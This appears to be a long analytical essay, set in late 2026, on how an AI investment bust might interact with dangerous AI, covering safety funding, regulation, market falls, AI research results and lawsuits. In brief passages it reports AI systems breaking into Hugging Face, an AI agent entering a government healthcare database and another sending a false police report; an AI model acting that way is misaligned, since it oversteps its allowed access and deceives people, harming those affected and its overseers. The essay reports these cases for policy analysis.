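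Political campaigning is more directly exposed to a bust. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A company short of cash could easily stop such gifts.

### Whose warnings would look wrong?

Todd also worried that a bust could make people who had warned loudly about AI look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and that new laws might be harder to pass for some years. He didn't think this reaction would be reasonable. If AI shares halved, he might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, but he would hardly change his mind about how much effort the problem deserves.

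Leicht explains why the reaction is likely anyway. Most experts on frontier AI policy earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than others expected. To persuade officials, they pointed to the most impressive test results and the largest investments. Officials keep notes of these meetings and would compare them with the news after a bust. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would be especially vulnerable, because supporting them requires believing in very rapid progress. Leicht adds that they have few natural allies, because the American right dislikes regulation and the left distrusts Silicon Valley's claims about how powerful AI will become.

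Leicht advises going quiet after a bust and returning when the conversation picks up again. Experts who insist they never ruled out a bust may be right, but Leicht thinks they will remind everyone of what they used to say. Leicht also sees little use in adding caveats beforehand, because sceptics quote them as signs of a coming collapse. Todd disagrees about the caveats and thinks it helps to be on record that a crash is possible. He also wants advocates to be more careful about promoting short-term capabilities.

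Silence might protect an expert's influence, but Leicht also forecasts that AI progress will continue through a bust. If experts stayed quiet for 18 months while developers kept releasing better models, officials would get little advice from them when they needed it most.

Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, offered a way to avoid the problem by arguing that the basic case for AI safety is older than the boom and doesn't depend on it (Piper 2024). The argument is that nothing we know of rules out AI that reasons as well as people do, and much faster. Such AI would be worth a great deal of money, so people will keep trying to build it, and releasing systems that act independently would be very dangerous while nobody knows how to supervise them. None of these claims is about when such AI will arrive or how AI companies' shares will perform. If a company promises a dangerous system and fails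 to build it, Piper thinks people should be glad of the extra time.

But Piper didn't expect most people to react that way. Many had come to equate "AI safety" with the claim that superintelligence was only a few years off, so if it didn't arrive, they would say the safety work had been unnecessary. Piper wrote this after Nvidia and Intel had lost more than a quarter of their market value in a few weeks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The fall didn't last, and Google and others kept investing, so it didn't seriously test the prediction.

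Safety advocates have better evidence now than they had in 2024. Piper thought then that the next generation of models probably wouldn't be dangerous, and much of the argument was about forecasts. Since then, OpenAI's Astra has turned unknown software flaws into working attacks. Safety groups can show officials that result even if OpenAI's valuation falls. They have no equally clear demonstration for biological weapons or loss of control, so a bust would weaken warnings about those risks more.

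### A chance to restrict weakened companies

Forum writer Remmelt Ellen thinks the period after a crash would be the best opportunity for new rules, apart from a near-catastrophe caused by AI. Ellen expects companies to be short of money, the press to turn on them, and their executives to be distracted and have less political influence. Ellen wants campaigners to have proposals ready, including limits on computing power, restrictions on collecting web data, worker protections, and liability for harm caused by AI products.

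Ellen accepts that a bust would make the public sceptical about AGI and make rules aimed at AGI harder to pass. The plan instead relies on environmentalists, artists, badly treated workers and experts on deepfakes, who all have their own reasons to want AI companies restricted.

Leicht expects much the same coalition to gain strength, and fears it. He thinks a bust would give populists an excuse to dismiss serious claims about AI and push through crude restrictions. So he and Ellen largely agree about what would happen but disagree about whether it would be good. One piece of evidence favours Ellen. In 2025 Congress dropped a proposal to stop states regulating AI, which Leicht counts as an early success for anti-technology populism. A few months later California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, which the proposed ban could have prevented.

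Not all popular restrictions would reduce the danger. A limit on computing power would directly restrict frontier training. Rules on web data would raise the cost of training, but developers already hold enormous datasets. Liability would do little to restrain a nearly bankrupt company unless the law also required it to carry insurance, and insurers might refuse to cover a catastrophe at any price.

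A bust also might not weaken AI companies politically. A start-up that can't pay its cloud bill will probably cut its lobbying, but Google and Microsoft could keep funding theirs. They could also tell legislators that new rules would eliminate even more jobs. After 2008, American banks were deeply unpopular and Congress passed a major law to control them, yet the largest banks are now bigger than before the crisis.

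### A plan written before the crash

The fullest plan for using a crash comes from Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) distinguishes a burst that mostly hurts technology companies, as in 2000, from a crash of the whole economy, as in 2008. Borrowing makes an economy-wide crash more likely, because pension funds and insurers supply much of the "private credit" that pays for data centres.

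The report argues that Congress wrote the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, too hastily. In the podcast interview *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Ramzanali cited one of the better results of that period, a new agency to protect consumers of financial products, as an example of the benefits of preparing. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed the agency in a journal article before the crisis.

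Ramzanali makes eight groups of proposals. The right-hand column below gives their likely effects on dangerous AI, which the report doesn't discuss.

| Proposal | Likely effect on dangerous AI |
|---|---|
| Ban suppliers from investing in their own customers if this helped cause the crash; make data-centre debt public; end state subsidies | Less money for developers that rely on suppliers |
| Prosecute any fraud | Little |
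| Buy failed data centres cheaply and run them as a public cloud | Keeps chips in use, possibly for safety research |
| Fund AI research that serves the public | Depends on the research |
| Extend unemployment insurance, hire laid-off technology workers for public projects, and end workplace surveillance | Little |
| Stop companies that own chips or data centres from also training models | Could hold back the developers most likely to survive a bust |
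| Regulate some digital companies like utilities, under a new agency | The agency could later oversee safety tests |
| Ban advertising, prices and wages based on surveillance | Cuts the profits that pay for AI at Google and Meta |

The proposal to separate data centres from models matters most here. Ramzanali calls it a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 rules that kept ordinary banking apart from trading in securities. Under it, Google could no longer own both its data centres and Google DeepMind. If Google sold DeepMind during a bust, DeepMind would have to buy computing power with its own income or with investors' money, just when investors were refusing to supply any. The bust would then put DeepMind in much the same position as OpenAI. But breaking up companies takes years, and the companies would certainly fight it in court.

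The report deals only with the economic effects of too much investment. It mentions national security incidents as a separate kind of crisis but doesn't discuss them further. Congress could therefore adopt all eight of its proposals without requiring anyone to test whether a model helps people make weapons.

A crash of the whole economy would also leave legislators little time for that question. In the 2008 crisis, nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes, according to Ramzanali. If the bubble burst as it did in 2000, though, technology companies might stay at the centre of attention.

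Ramzanali argues that politics changes drastically in a crisis, so proposals that look hopeless today might pass. Members of both parties in Congress are interested in the issue, but they want different things. Warren, now a Democratic senator, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn both spoke at a Vanderbilt event on a possible AI crash. Vanderbilt Law School quotes Blackburn calling for "one AI rulebook" that would give companies the certainty to invest. A national rulebook could replace state laws with something stronger or weaker, depending on how Congress wrote it.

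### What happened in late 2026

The fall in AI share prices in November 2026 gives an early, weak test of these predictions. There is little sign that people reacted as the pessimists would have expected, by deciding that AI had been overrated and losing interest in its dangers. The statement against Anthropic that month was about AI becoming too powerful, and Anthropic then paused new model releases at the end of the month.

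The debate about money grew, as the campaign against rescuing AI companies showed, but financial concerns seem to have arisen alongside safety concerns without replacing them.

The elections aren't evidence of how a bust affects politics, because the vote helped to cause the sell-off. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races, but that campaign groups favouring safety rules did well and those backed by the industry did poorly. It considered strong federal legislation much more likely than before. But even with a Democratic Congress, a bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

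The test is weak because only prices fell. There was no general financing freeze, since investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares that month. There was also no wave of lay-offs or bank failures to distract people.

Laws already in force are less exposed to changes of mood. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The New York law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law taking effect at about the same time will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

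A bust would expose some gaps in these laws. OpenAI's revenue could fall by 95% and still exceed the threshold of $500 million a year, but a small company that bought a failed developer's models might fall below it. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, too little to make a developer delay a release it needs to pay its cloud bill. A bust could also shrink the state budgets that pay for enforcement. California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, many of whom own technology shares.

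### Attention falls while capability rises

Optimists and pessimists both have reason to fear a bust in which people stop paying attention to AI while it keeps improving. Todd warned that a bust could harm safety work without delaying AI much. Ellen's plan has the same weakness, since Ellen expects companies to be vulnerable only briefly. If campaigners miss that opportunity, the surviving companies will recover with fewer rivals and no new rules.

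If lenders refused all new AI deals from January 2027 but honoured the old ones, safety donors would lose money within weeks, while developers could keep releasing larger models until about the end of 2028. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. If it took as long to pass an AI law, the law would arrive in about November 2028, after most of those models had come out.

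Reserves would help safety groups through this period. If a group spends $10 million a year and gets $8 million of it from donors with AI shares, it would be $4 million a year short if those donors halved their gifts. Reserves of $6 million would let it keep all its staff for 18 months, and $8 million would let it keep them for the full two years.

Slower AI progress would give safety researchers more time, as Piper hoped, but only if their own work didn't slow even more. Suppose a dangerous system and a reliable safeguard against it are each three years away. If a bust slows AI progress by a quarter and safety research by half, the system arrives after four years and the safeguard after six. If it slows AI progress by half and safety research by a quarter, the safeguard arrives after four years and the system after six.

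## What did the fall in AI markets in autumn 2026 show?

Between early October and early December 2026, many AI companies' share prices fell sharply while AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. These two months are therefore a partial test of whether an AI investment bust and dangerous AI can happen together.

| 2026 | Money | Capability |
|---|---|---|
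| January–September | Quarterly funding for AI companies falls from $239 billion to $153 billion, then to $103 billion | OpenAI's Astra reaches the company's Critical level for cyberattack (September) |
| 6 October | Nvidia's shares close at a record | OpenAI releases an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
| 14–15 October | CoreWeave's shares fall more than 15% in a day, and the yield on its 2031 bonds passes 16% | |
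| 5 November | The Nasdaq falls 5.5% after the midterm elections | |
| 10 November | CoreWeave rules out new unsecured borrowing at current rates | Anthropic declares its threshold for automated research met |
| 12–17 November | Nvidia's chief executive resigns, and its loss of value since 6 October reaches nearly $2 trillion | |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading after a record offering of about $81 billion | |
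| 23–24 November | | Anthropic and OpenAI release proofs of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI settles the exponent of matrix multiplication |
| 30 November | | Anthropic publishes results on lattice cryptography |
| Early December | Anthropic's shares trade about 45% above their offer price | The US National Security Agency reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research |

### CoreWeave's debts

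The fall began with CoreWeave, a neocloud that owed about $50 billion. On 13 October a venture capitalist posted a chart on X showing that the yield on $1.25 billion of CoreWeave's bonds had briefly passed 15%. The company's shares fell 15.5% the next day (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). By 15 October the yield was above 16% (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount*).

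A bond's yield is the yearly return to somebody who buys it at today's price, so it rises when the price falls. A five-year bond that pays $10 a year and returns $100 at the end yields 10% to a buyer who pays $100 and about 16% to one who pays $80. The fall in the price of CoreWeave's bonds didn't reduce the money it had already raised by selling them, but anyone lending to it on similar terms would now want a return close to the bonds' new yield. Borrowing another $10 billion at 16% would cost $1.6 billion a year in interest.

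Investors can also buy insurance against a default. Insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about 10% of the insured sum each year, which BNN Bloomberg translated into a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. A standard approximation gives the same answer:

chance of default = 1 − e^(−sT / (1 − R))

Here s is the yearly cost of the insurance, T is the number of years and R is the share of their money lenders recover after a default. With s = 10%, T = 5 and R = 50%, the chance of default is 63%. If lenders expected to recover only 20%, each default would cost the insurer more, so the same price would imply a chance of about 46%. Insurers also charge extra for taking on the risk, so the true chance was probably lower than the headline figure. It was still very high for a company with contracts to supply some of the largest buyers of computing power.

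The fear spread quickly to companies in a similar position. Deutscher reports that shares in three other cloud and data-centre companies fell more than 10% on 14 October, and that Oracle, which has also borrowed heavily, fell 8.8%. Dell and the chipmaker AMD, which sell equipment to neoclouds, fell too. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that the market was being irrational and that the company's backlog of signed contracts more than covered its debts. The backlog was $104 billion in June, about twice the debt. But it is future revenue rather than profit, and CoreWeave has to buy and run the chips to earn most of it.

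CoreWeave's next results supported both sides. Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier and the backlog had grown to $132.5 billion. But operating income for the quarter was only $207 million, about a quarter of what CoreWeave paid in interest, so the company needs either fast growth or patient lenders.

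CoreWeave then said that it would not issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 if yields stayed where they were. It could still borrow against its customer contracts, and was planning such a loan at 7% to 7.5%. That was less than half the yield on its 2031 bonds, presumably because the lenders would rely more on its customers' payments than on CoreWeave itself. It also expected about $9 billion in advance payments from customers within three months. It raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion and kept the top at $39 billion.

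### Why Nvidia lost a third of its value

Nvidia was worth about $5.88 trillion at its October peak and $4.31 trillion on 9 November, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). The steepest falls before that date came just after the midterm elections. Voters in several states had passed most of 41 ballot measures to slow data centre construction, as Gioino (2026) noted in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

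On 4 November, Vistra, a power company, lost 14% and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, lost 13%, but some of the largest technology companies rose. Limits on new data centres may help companies that already own plenty of them. The next day almost the whole industry fell. An index of chip companies lost 12%, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose to a record of almost 12.7% a year, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). By then, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, had lost at least half their value since 6 October, and the Nasdaq had lost nearly 12%.

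Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a matter of personal conduct, and that the shares opened 13% lower that day. His departure may matter a great deal to Nvidia, but it is very weak evidence about demand for AI.

The dates roughly separate the causes. Nvidia had already lost nearly $1.4 trillion in value by 6 November, the Friday before Huang resigned (Puri, *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*, 2026). A week later the loss was about $1.8 trillion (Euronews, *Nvidia has lost nearly $2tn in value*, 2026). More than three-quarters of the fall came before the week he left, so most of it has to come from borrowing costs, politics and doubts about the return on AI spending rather than from the scandal.

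Nvidia's shares lost 26% between the start of November and the 28th, even though its quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). A share's price can fall this way without any loss of customers. In the formula D / (r − g), where D is the payout, r the return investors require and g the growth they expect, a share with a $1 payout, a required return of 10% and expected growth of 5% is worth $20. If investors start to require 11.5% and expect growth of 4%, it is worth $13.33, a third less. Both changes are plausible because interest rates had risen since late summer and voters had just given investors a reason to expect slower building.

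In the autumn the biggest supplier lost a third of its value, while investors queued to buy shares in a model developer. Wang and Chen might have led investors to expect a different pattern in May, when they trusted the prices of the largest suppliers more than those of private model developers. A few weeks of trading can't prove them wrong about what the companies are worth, but it shows how hard it is to predict which part of the industry a bust would hit.

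### Which kind of bust was it?

The price fall was severe for the neoclouds, large for Nvidia and modest for technology shares as a whole. The Nasdaq lost about 12%, compared with more than three-quarters after March 2000. A bust also has to last, and two months is too short to tell whether this fall will.

Financing partly froze. Unsecured loans had become too expensive to be worthwhile for companies like CoreWeave. Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, retreated from a planned share offering in October. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes David Lebovitz of JPMorgan, who thought markets were leaving behind their "blind enthusiasm for all things AI" and starting to distinguish between different companies and different ways of raising money.

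The figures for AI funding look more alarming. According to a tracking website, funding fell by 57% between the first and third quarters of 2026. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) uses the site's figures to argue that the era of unlimited spending is over. But a few very large deals can dominate a quarter, so a drop from an unusually high start may mean only that the biggest companies had already raised what they needed. The drop also came while share prices were still rising towards October's record, so it wasn't a reaction to their later fall.

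Borrowing, by contrast, was rising. Minevich also cites a Morgan Stanley projection that companies would issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the year before. They had issued almost $236 billion by the end of May, and would reach the projected total if they kept borrowing at about the same pace, $47 billion a month. Lenders were asking for higher yields and stricter terms, but Morgan Stanley evidently didn't expect them to stop lending.

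The strongest evidence against a general freeze is Anthropic's share offering. After the fall of 5 November, some analysts wondered whether the company would have to delay it. Two weeks later, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares closed 17% higher on their first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The offering raised about four-fifths as much as all AI companies raised in the third quarter, according to the tracking website.

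Trading afterwards was erratic. Terrats (2026) noted in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the shares dropped below $83 within a week, and by 4 December Fortune put them about 45% above that price. Nothing about Anthropic's models or customers changed enough in a fortnight to justify swings of that size, so the share price was a poor measure of AI progress. OpenAI was also still finding investors despite its heavy losses.

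The companies' latest reports showed no sign of a spending cut. Fitzgerald put the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion at the end of October, almost the same as in July. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about as much as they spent in the previous quarter, which was a record. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) saw strong demand for AI in the results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

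Two developments hinted at how a cut might begin. First, the four companies stopped raising their plans, after raising them by at least about $75 billion between January and July. Second, Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Microsoft had the money, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) shows, but it couldn't spend it on data centres that weren't ready. By early November, Microsoft was reportedly watching some neocloud projects more closely. If neoclouds can't borrow, the first visible effect may be late deliveries to their richer customers, well before anyone cancels an order.

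These reports also came too early to be conclusive. The four companies published their plans a week before the worst day of selling, and Nvidia's strong quarter ended in October. The four companies gave their first forecasts for 2026 in January 2026, so the next real check should be their forecasts for 2027, due in January 2027.

Politics could reduce spending even if lenders and shareholders don't. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. If, as an upper limit, the whole world lost 30% of that year's new computing power, a total stock that would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold would grow 2.05-fold. Growth would slow noticeably but not stop, and developers could avoid part of the slowdown by building in states and countries that want the data centres.

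### What AI systems did in the same weeks

On the day Nvidia's shares reached their record, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems, such as scheduling or dividing up a network, are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the problem exactly. For example, one fast method for dividing a network into two groups always achieves at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links between the groups. The proof means that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP, which almost nobody believes. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof.

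In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the 1970s. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table of numbers, although a short one can compute the closely related determinant. Aaronson describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

A day later, OpenAI released a proof that the fastest way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n^2.25 steps. The best known exponent before 2026 was about 2.37 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*).

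This last result doesn't yet let a developer short of chips in a bust train a bigger model. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices, and for matrices with a million rows, the lower exponent means about a fifth as many steps. But the exponent leaves out fixed overhead, which was so large in earlier record-holding methods that they saved time only on matrices far bigger than anyone uses.

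These three results are evidence of general capability, though none of them helps anybody cause mass harm. AI systems can now do long pieces of original research on problems that defeated specialists for decades, which fits METR's finding that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. This is indirectly relevant to how dangerous AI is, because a system that can do research in mathematics may also be able to do research on AI.

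Mathematics is also an unusually favourable test. A computer can check a proof, so a developer can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. An attacker looking for a way into a computer system has the same advantage, but someone developing a biological weapon doesn't. The proofs are therefore better evidence about cyberattacks and automated research than about biology.

Anthropic's results of 30 November bear on danger more directly. An internal Claude model produced four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to stay secure even against quantum computers. Governments have begun to adopt these codes. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three give reasons to trust some kinds of lattice systems, as The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) explains.

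The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, meaning that the number of steps grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might take 2^1024 steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2^100, which is still about 10^30 steps, far too many to carry out. The numbers for real attacks differ, but a theoretical breakthrough can still be harmless in practice because it takes too many steps.

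The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack doesn't break the American standards, though they expect it to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026).

The unpublished work may matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about other weaknesses they had found. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced no pause but said they had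 restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A request like that suggests officials take the risk seriously. Outsiders can't tell from it how serious the risk is, because they can't examine the weaknesses, and an intelligence agency may have its own reasons for wanting to control them. But codes protect bank transfers, medical records and military messages, so a practical way to break a widely used one could do damage on the scale of California's $1 billion threshold. Of everything AI systems are known to have done that autumn, this comes closest to a new danger, and it emerged while investors were arguing about whether AI was worth the money.

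The autumn of 2026 is good evidence that AI can keep improving while prices fall. It can't show how a spending cut lasting several years would affect progress, and no frontier developer has been through one. Developers had paid for the chips and research behind November's results long before October. If training and testing take about nine months, as assumed earlier, they began work on the models behind those results around February 2026, in the quarter when AI funding was at its highest. Even if every company had stopped buying chips in November, models that benefited from chips already bought would keep appearing until late 2027 or early 2028.

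### Did AI cause the November outages?

Between 12 and 17 November, computer failures disrupted American airlines, banks and offices. Microsoft's email and office software had problems for almost 24 hours. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

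Some people immediately suspected AI, including Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who told Fox News he believed superintelligence was responsible (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). If he had been right, dangerous AI would have arrived during a market rout. But officials had no evidence that the failures were connected, and they ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* attributes the halt to a technical problem. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a router that failed during routine maintenance (Boggs 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*).

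AI did play a part in some of the other failures. AI models now find software flaws so quickly that technical staff struggle to repair them all before attackers can exploit them, and a hasty repair can break something else. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Fortune that such botched repairs caused the bank outages and the failure of an internal communications system at the NSA. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, adds that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

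These outages don't count as dangerous AI, because nobody reported mass harm and people chose and installed the faulty repairs. But they do show that AI's skill at finding flaws already imposes large costs on organisations that have never trained a model, whatever happens to AI share prices.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that he hopes the number of newly found flaws will peak and then decline as companies repair the underlying problems. If a bust slowed the development of better models, defenders would have time to work through the backlog of flaws. But if it caused a recession, banks and hospitals might cut the staff who make the repairs, while attackers would still have the models they already use.

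## In what order could the two happen, and how likely is each order?

An AI investment bust could come before dangerous AI or after it, or a single cause could bring on both. The danger of cyberattack has arguably come first, since OpenAI declared Astra Critical in September 2026 and AI share prices started falling in October. Astra didn't cause the fall, which may not last. For biological weapons and loss of control, either the bust or the danger could still come first.

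### Bust first

Suppose AI companies cut their spending sharply in 2027. Dangerous AI could follow within a few years only if the chips the companies already have are enough to build it, or if investors come back.

Chips already bought or financed would let developers keep releasing better models for one to four years, depending on how many contracts survived. That would probably be long enough to develop a dangerous ability that was six months away when the bust began, but one that was three years away would probably need new funding.

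Even after investment recovered, better models would take time to arrive. Large data centres take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to build. If investors returned at the start of 2029, new sites would open between early 2030 and the middle of 2032, and developers would need most of another year to train and test a model there. Investors sometimes return quickly. Nvidia's shares fell about 60% in 2022, and the present boom began before the year ended. But a recovery as slow as the one after the late 1980s would come too late for the bust and dangerous AI to count as happening together.

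This order also requires the bust to have a cause other than a technical plateau. If investors leave because models have stopped improving, neither old chips nor new money will produce a dangerous system soon.

### Danger first

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, thinks a single accident could end the AI boom. He compares the risk to the Hindenburg, a German airship that burst into flames while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Film of the fire went around the world, and Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, quotes him as saying that airships were "a dead technology from that point on". Wooldridge sees AI as another promising technology that companies are selling before testing it properly. Possible disasters include a deadly software update for self-driving cars, or a bad decision by an AI that brings down a large company.

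Airships were unusually easy to give up because aeroplanes would soon offer a faster way across the Atlantic. People have kept flying in aeroplanes despite many crashes. A business that stopped trusting one developer's AI would probably try another developer's before going back to working without AI. AI accidents so far haven't put investors off for long. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Nvidia's shares still reached a record in October. But nobody died in that incident, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react to one that killed hundreds of people.

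Neither of Wooldridge's examples requires AI that is dangerous in the way California's law describes. A driving system can kill people because it drives badly. Such an accident could start a bust years before anyone built a system able to help with a biological weapon, and the bust would then come before AI that is dangerous in the law's sense.

Courts could also stop the boom. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The order they seek would cover more capable systems and would also bar AI from independently conducting or directing research into them (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

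The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and, in large part, on the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also lists smaller incidents, such as an AI agent getting into an Australian government healthcare database and another sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

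The groups have a hard case to win. They must persuade a judge that developing these models is unlawful, that it has harmed the groups themselves, and that the court should stop development instead of requiring better safeguards. To show harm, they argue that they have had to divert money and staff from other work.

If the plaintiffs won, the companies could presumably keep selling the models they already have. But investors have paid for growth, so share prices would probably fall sharply. The companies would also have much less reason to buy chips for training. Developers outside the lawsuit, including Chinese developers, could continue their work, so the court order might cause a bust without removing the danger.

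Three days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone. California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also wants an injunction, but California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable, given how OpenAI ran its tests. Because his case is narrower, it is probably easier to win, but a victory would also be more likely to change how OpenAI tests its models than to end the boom.

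Antitrust law can also hinder a coordinated slowdown. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a case in which the plaintiffs say four developers broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate efforts to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and concedes that some kinds of coordination would need government support to be legal.

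Finally, developers might withhold models they had counted on selling. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, along with senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed it, and explains that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors.

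Suppose two developers each have a risky new model. If both wait, each earns $10 billion. If both release, each earns $6 billion, because accidents and price cuts reduce their profits. If only one releases, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each developer therefore earns more by releasing: $14 billion instead of $10 billion if the other waits, and $6 billion instead of $2 billion if the other releases. So both release, and each earns $4 billion less than if both had waited.

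Companies sometimes hold back anyway. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Investors took Anthropic's pause calmly, judging by its share price four days later, and the company had enough cash to wait for a while. This route would end in a bust only if several developers held back long enough to miss payments on their computing contracts. In his November sequel, Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for speed limits instead.

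### A common cause: interest rates

Investors' expectations of powerful AI might help to cause a bust. The argument begins with *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), in which the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish asked what bond markets would do if people thought AI was about to transform the world.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today. So do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The simplest version of the theory is:

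r = δ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With δ at 1%, γ at 1, expected growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth instead, the rate rises to 11%. If they still expect 2% growth but also a 5% chance of extinction each year, it rises to 8%.

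Chow and colleagues supported the first half of this with data. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89, they found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. In an earlier online version, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

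Higher interest rates could then lead to a bust by making new data centres unprofitable. Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion for a data centre that will earn a fixed $1 billion a year after running costs. It would make $300 million a year at 7% interest but lose $100 million a year at 11%, so at the higher rate it wouldn't build.

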